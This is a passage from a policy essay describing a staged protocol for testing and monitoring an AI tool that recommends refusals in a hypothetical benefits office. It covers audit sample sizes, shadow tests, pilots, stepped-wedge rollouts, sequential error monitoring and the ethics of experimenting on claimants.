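The office checks the law first because a lawyer can find an unlawful rule by reading a single file, as one could have done with Robodebt. It then works with claimants, welfare advisers and caseworkers to list ways the tool could fail. An adviser might point out that the tool treats an unanswered letter as a refusal to cooperate, which would penalise people who have just been in hospital. The office can then plan tests that include such people.

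The office should also ask whether any available tool could be accurate enough. Saxena, Jung and colleagues argue in *AI Mismatches* (2025) that many AI projects fail because the task demands better performance than anyone can realistically achieve. A rough transcript is good enough for a voicemail, for example, but not for a court case. They studied 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, and drew up seven charts for spotting such gaps before development begins. They have tried the charts on only six case studies, so there is little evidence yet that using them prevents harm. But the question takes almost no effort to ask, and a realistic answer could keep the office from buying a tool that can't do the job.

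Next, the office decides to stop using the tool if wrongful refusals exceed one per 1,000 claims, or 400 a year. Even within that limit, it still owes each person wrongly refused their money. Other harms need different limits. The office might accept late payment in one claim out of 50, but suspend the tool after a single eviction caused by a wrongful refusal.

For comparison, the office measures the officers' own rate of wrongful refusals in the same way. It publishes all of this before testing begins, as with the preset standard for the children's social care models, and names an official outside the project who can stop it.

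### Tests that affect nobody

The office first runs the tool on closed claims that specialists have decided again, because the original decisions may have been wrong. It adds difficult claims, such as one from a person with two part-time jobs, or one whose crucial medical letter is on the last page of a long file. These tests can reveal serious faults in a few days, but not how often a fault will occur, because the office chose the cases for their difficulty.

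The shadow test provides that estimate. Officers decide new claims as usual while the tool records what it would have recommended. Specialists then decide a random sample of the same claims without seeing the officer's decision or the tool's recommendation. The office counts every wrong recommendation to refuse as a wrongful refusal, which is cautious because officers would catch some of them.

The number of recommendations the specialists must audit depends on how many errors they find. If they find none in about 3,000 audits, they can rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The table assumes that each review takes 30 minutes and that a specialist's time costs £40 per hour.

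| Wrongful refusals found | Audits needed | Hours | Cost | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,500 | £60,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 2,370 | £94,800 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 3,150 | £126,000 | 97% |

The office should choose one row in advance. If it instead started with 3,000 audits, extended to 4,740 after one error, and extended to 6,300 after a second, a bad tool would have three chances to pass. A tool with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

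The last row is the best choice if the office can afford 6,300 audits. A tool with a tenth of the tolerable error rate would fail the 3,000-claim test a quarter of the time, because a single error is enough to fail. With 6,300 audits and up to two errors allowed, that tool would almost always pass, while a tool with twice the tolerable rate would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts.

The audit shows whether there would be many more wrongful refusals than the 400 a year that the office has decided to tolerate. It does not prevent those 400. If a wrongly refused claimant loses £1,000 on average before the office corrects the mistake, 400 wrongful refusals cost claimants £400,000 a year, and 800 cost them £800,000. Spending £126,000 once to tell these two rates apart is easy to justify.

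The office could spend less by reviewing 1,260 files instead of 6,300. It would mix the roughly 630 recommended refusals with an equal number of recommendations to pay, though its estimate of wrong payments would be less precise. A recommendation to pay can't be a wrongful refusal, but specialists who received only refusals would know the tool's answer and would no longer be judging blind. The office also needs to know how often the tool recommends paying claims that it should refuse.

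The office can also save time when comparing the tool with its officers by reviewing only the claims on which they disagree. When both give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those claims can't show which makes more mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 claims out of 20,000. Specialists review those 1,000 and find that officers wrongly refused 40 people whom the tool would have paid, while the tool would have wrongly refused 20 whom officers paid. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. After 500 hours of work, the office would have good evidence that the tool was better. It would still need the random audit to learn how many mistakes the two have in common.

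Small groups need samples of their own. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute about 150 claims to a random sample of 3,000, and even if the audit found no errors in those claims, an error rate of 2% for the group would still be plausible. To apply the limit of 1 in 1,000 to that group, the office would have to audit 2,850 more of its claims, which would take another 1,425 hours. It might accept a looser limit of 1 in 500 for each small group, which takes half as many audits in total. When it calculates the overall error rate, it has to reduce the weight of the group's claims so that they count for 5%.

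### A live pilot with a second decision

The live pilot shows how officers and claimants behave when the recommendations affect real decisions. Two of the office's 40 branches use the tool for eight weeks, which covers about 3,100 claims. A second officer decides every claim separately before the decision takes effect, which adds roughly 1,540 hours of work. Supervisors also plant some wrong recommendations and intercept any that the first officer accepts.

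Claimants should receive a provisional payment while the second officer reviews a refusal, because back pay can't undo an eviction. With about 310 refusals, an extra week's payment of £100 in each case would cost at most £31,000.

The office should use ordinary staff with ordinary caseloads for at least part of the pilot, since volunteers with spare time may catch more mistakes. If officers accept too many of the planted errors, the office should fix the training or the screens and repeat the pilot. It should also check that it has enough people to hear appeals and correct mistakes across the whole service.

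Public bodies sometimes hold a tool at this stage for such reasons. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a large public education system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other analyses children's reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team built an early version of the photograph tool within two months, but getting access to more schools took over six months longer. Before wider use of the reading tool, internal reviewers required a comparison with existing screening, limits on who could see the scores, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff.

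Legara and colleagues propose that an institution decide separately whether it is ready for internal testing, a limited pilot or broader use. They derived their framework from these two cases and do not claim to have shown that it predicts success. Still, the referral requirement would be a sensible condition for a benefits tool too, because an office that can't act on the problems it finds in two branches is unlikely to manage with 40.

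### Expanding in random order

If the live pilot succeeds, the office extends the tool to ten branches at a time. It can learn much more from the rollout if it chooses the order by lottery, a design called a stepped-wedge trial.

| Branches | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old process | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Group B | Old process | Old process | Tool | Tool | Tool |
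| Group C | Old process | Old process | Old process | Tool | Tool |
| Group D | Old process | Old process | Old process | Old process | Tool |

Suppose group B gets the tool in the third quarter, and the share of its claims still undecided after four weeks rises from 6% to 8%. Over the same period, a national staff shortage raises the share from 6% to 10% in groups C and D, which still use the old process. Group B is doing two percentage points better than those groups, but a before-and-after comparison of group B alone would suggest that the tool causes delays.

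*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) calls this a vertical comparison, because it compares groups within the same period. A horizontal comparison follows one group over time. Most analyses combine the two and adjust for general trends. The paper recommends relying mainly on periods when only some groups have the intervention, which rules out most of the evidence from the fifth quarter.

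The agency also has to repeat its training for each group, keep the waiting branches involved and resist requests to change the order. Ideally, branches would not know their starting dates in advance, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, but they may need the dates to prepare. Individual claims suit the design fairly well, because an officer usually decides each one entirely under the old process or entirely with the tool.

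The main weakness of a stepped wedge design for testing a tool that might be dangerous is that every branch is due to receive the tool. *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006) describes the design as particularly relevant when researchers expect an intervention to do more good than harm. The benefits office should therefore decide separately whether to add each new group, and cancel the remaining steps if a stop rule applies.

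UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, ran a stepped-wedge trial of AI software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. It chose the design because giving the software to everyone at once was impractical, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*. The Colorado child-protection trial showed that a government agency can randomise the use of a risk score, though it did so by household.

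An agency with only a few branches could randomise by day instead. The UK government guidance suggests switching the tool on for a random half of the staff each day, but warns that alternating may confuse people and make the results less realistic.

### Checking often without raising false alarms

The office now audits a random sample of refusals every week and wants to know as soon as the error rate exceeds the limit. Running a standard statistical test every month increases the risk of a false alarm, because a 5% test has a 5% chance of one each time. If the office tests the accumulated results ten times, a tool exactly at the limit has about a 19% chance of causing at least one false alarm. If it tests each month's results separately, the chance is 40%.

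Dividing the 5% among the ten tests would prevent this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that simple corrections are too conservative when the tests share data. The office would then be slow to notice a real problem.

A stopping boundary solves this by requiring stronger evidence from the beginning. One usable method is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After *n* audits, *k* of which found a wrongful refusal, the office calculates:

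score = (*p*₁/*p*₀)ᵏ × [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *p*₀ is the tolerable error rate, and *p*₁ is a higher rate that the office wants to detect quickly. The office stops using the tool if the score ever reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability it will accept.

For the benefits office, *p*₀ is 1% of refusals, or 1 in 1,000 claims, because the tool refuses a tenth of claims. If *p*₁ is 2%, each wrongful refusal doubles the score and each correct one reduces it by about 1%. With α at 5%, the boundary is 20.

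When exactly 1% of refusals are wrong, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Each audit usually lowers it slightly and occasionally doubles it, but on average multiplies it by 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1. A gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. Because of this result, called Ville's inequality, the office can check the score after every audit and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

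| Refusals audited | Errors expected at the tolerable rate | Errors that would fail a single 5% test | Errors that reach the stopping boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 300 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

Being able to check the results at any time means the office needs two or three more errors before it stops. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the score would reach the boundary after about 830 audits on average, or roughly 21 weeks at 40 refusals a week. If the rate tripled to 3%, it would take about 300 audits, or seven and a half weeks. The office can mix 40 recommendations to pay in with each week's refusals so that the auditor doesn't know which is which. The work would take one person full time and cost about £83,000 a year.

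A long record with few errors can delay the detection of a new fault. After a year, the score may be far below 1, and the fault would first have to raise it back to that level. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the evaluator keeps starting new tests while the old ones continue. The benefits office could start a new score every quarter. To keep the total chance of a false alarm from a year's four scores at 5%, it would raise each boundary from 20 to 80. Detecting a doubling would then take about 350 more audits.

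Whenever the supplier changes the model, the office should also rerun the difficult cases and a short shadow test, then start a new score. If the supplier won't say when it makes these changes, the office should not rely on the tool for refusals.

The same idea can reveal a gap between two groups. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023), the auditor repeatedly takes one result from each group and multiplies the score by 1 + λ(*Y*₁ − *Y*₂). In the benefits office, *Y* would be 1 if the office wrongly refused an honest claimant and 0 if it paid them. The auditor uses earlier results to set λ, a number between −1 and 1, before looking at the next pair. If λ is 0.5, the score grows by half when only the first group's claimant was wrongly refused, halves when only the second group's was, and stays the same when the outcomes match.

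Chugg and colleagues tested the method on credit, census and insurance data, not in a running public service. Wrongful refusals are so rare in the invented office that most pairs would match, and the method could take many thousands of audits to find a gap. It is better suited to common errors, such as needless fraud investigations. The basic version also treats any difference as unfair, so an agency would usually want a variant that tolerates small differences. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops such tests, aiming to use as few queries as possible. Its experiments use a fixed pool of test cases, which would be convenient for checking an updated model before it handles any claims.

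None of these methods can correct for bad audits. If auditors miss half of the wrongful refusals, a tool that wrongly refuses people at twice the tolerable rate will look acceptable indefinitely.

### What medicine can teach

Medical researchers test AI in a similar sequence. They test a system on old records, run it silently in a hospital, try it on a small number of patients, compare it with ordinary care in a large trial and then monitor it. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report when they try a system on a small number of patients. The guideline, DECIDE-AI, has 27 items, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped write it.

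Several of the items would improve government evaluations immediately. Researchers have to explain how they defined and looked for serious errors, and report how often these occurred, their apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them. They must also report how they chose and trained users, how often users disagreed with the system and how the software changed during the study. Under these requirements, the Home Office's evaluation of its asylum summaries would have had to describe the mistakes in the 9% of summaries that specialists removed.

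DECIDE-AI is a limited model because, as Vasey and colleagues say, it sets minimum standards for reporting and is not intended to guide how researchers conduct a study. A team that did not measure how users learned can comply by saying so and explaining why. The guideline also treats a comparison group as optional at this stage, partly because researchers can often learn about ordinary care from earlier data. Benefits offices seldom have such data on their own wrongful refusals, so they need a comparison group.

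*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes a hospital programme similar to the first half of this protocol. The team tested imaging software on 10,000 past cases that two expert radiologists had judged independently, with a third settling disagreements. In a three-month pilot, the software and a radiologist then read each new scan separately. Full use began after they agreed more than 90% of the time, and monthly audits followed. The sequence is good, but the passing score is a poor safety standard. Software that agreed with the radiologist on 91% of scans would pass even if it made a serious error on one scan in 20.

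Medicine often skips stages as well. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 76% used only past data, and 64% reported technical performance without saying how the system fitted into clinical work. Randomised trials show why the later stages matter. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 of them and found a positive direction of effect in 74%. But in one trial, clinicians accepted few of the AI's alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve, even though the AI found many more potentially missing diagnoses than standard practice did.

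The comparison with medicine also fails in more basic ways. Patients can usually decline a trial and receive ordinary treatment, but claimants can't take their claim to another benefits office. An agency under pressure to save money may gain from a wrongful refusal, whereas a doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A regulator can approve a drug that harms a few people because it helps many more, but a benefits office has no right to withhold one person's legal entitlement because the tool pays everyone else faster. And a supplier can change a model overnight, while a drug's formula stays the same after the trial.

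### Cost, delay and the harm of waiting

The hypothetical protocol costs £126,000 for the shadow audit, about £62,000 for the second decisions in the live pilot and £83,000 a year for monitoring, excluding any extra samples for small groups. That is a lot for a small project, but it comes to less than 70 pence per claim in the first year for a tool that helps decide whether people have money for food. A small council that can't afford it could share a shadow audit with other councils using the same tool, then run its own live pilot to see how its staff use it.

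Delay is a more serious objection, because the existing process may be hurting people too. If officers wrongly refuse three claims in 1,000 and the tool would wrongly refuse only one, then each year of testing means 800 more people are wrongly denied benefits. Waiting for perfect evidence could therefore do more harm than taking a reasonable risk.

But the office doesn't know the tool is better until it has compared them, and the comparison doesn't have to take long. About 7,700 claims arrive every week, so the shadow test would have enough cases within days. The audit takes longer, but 12 specialists working 35 hours a week could finish it in under eight weeks. Much of the delay depends on how many reviewers the office is willing to pay.

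The office should be ready to change its limit if the comparison shows that the limit is unreasonable. A tool that wrongly refuses two claims in 1,000 fails the standard but would still spare 400 people a year if officers wrongly refuse three. Officials could adopt it as a temporary improvement, but they should explain the decision publicly and set a date for meeting the original limit, rather than quietly raise the limit after the result. They should also ask why officers make so many mistakes, since the shadow test may have revealed a problem that better training could fix sooner.

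### Experimenting on claimants

A serious objection to the live pilot and the random rollout is that they make claimants subjects of an experiment they did not choose, and those who need the money can't easily refuse. A second officer and a provisional payment reduce the risk in the pilot, but those protections end when the tool spreads to more branches.

Launching the tool everywhere at once would expose more people, and the office would learn less. Hargreaves and colleagues think a stepped-wedge trial is easiest to justify when an agency already plans to introduce something in phases. They argue that when the main purpose is research, making some groups wait is ethically justified only if there is real uncertainty about the effect. Wilder and Zhou add that researchers owe participants a careful design, since a field experiment affects them directly and a badly designed one wastes their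 contribution.

The office should tell claimants when the tool contributed to a decision, offer a decision without it where possible, and have an independent ethics committee approve the plan. The UK guidance recommends consulting such a committee, but in its hypothetical grant example the evaluators find no ethical reason against random assignment, even though a wrongly rejected applicant would lose a grant. A benefits office should consider more carefully whether random assignment is ethical.

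### Harms outside every sample

An audit of claims cannot detect harm to people who never make one. If news of the tool frightens 10,000 eligible people into not applying, the office will receive 390,000 claims instead of 400,000, and auditing every one of them would not reveal the problem. The staged rollout may reveal part of it. If applications fell by 5% in branches with the tool and stayed level elsewhere, the office would have a strong reason to investigate. But if national news coverage caused the fear, applications would fall everywhere, and comparing branches would not help. The office would have to ask welfare advisers, food banks and people who had started an application but not finished it whether the tool was deterring people from applying.

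Other objections, such as the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check in Amsterdam, don't depend on counting, so the protocol gives the people affected a say before the office spends money on testing. It can make officials hear an objection and answer it publicly, but it can't make them act on it.

### What a low-risk tool can skip

An agency can use a simpler protocol if the user can easily spot a mistake and would bear most of the harm, as with a tool that shortens an official's own emails. It can skip the 6,300 audits, the shadow test, the second decisions and the random rollout. It should still check that it can legally send the data to the supplier, test the tool on a few dozen ordinary and difficult examples, and give staff a simple way to report problems.

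A benefits office can also lower the risk by restricting what the tool does. If the tool can only approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to an officer without a recommendation, it can't recommend a wrongful refusal. The office could then use a smaller audit, aimed mainly at wrong payments, and check that claimants sent to an officer do not wait much longer than before.

The exemption should apply to a particular use, not to the product. If staff start using the email tool to summarise phone calls with claimants, the agency should go back to the first step.
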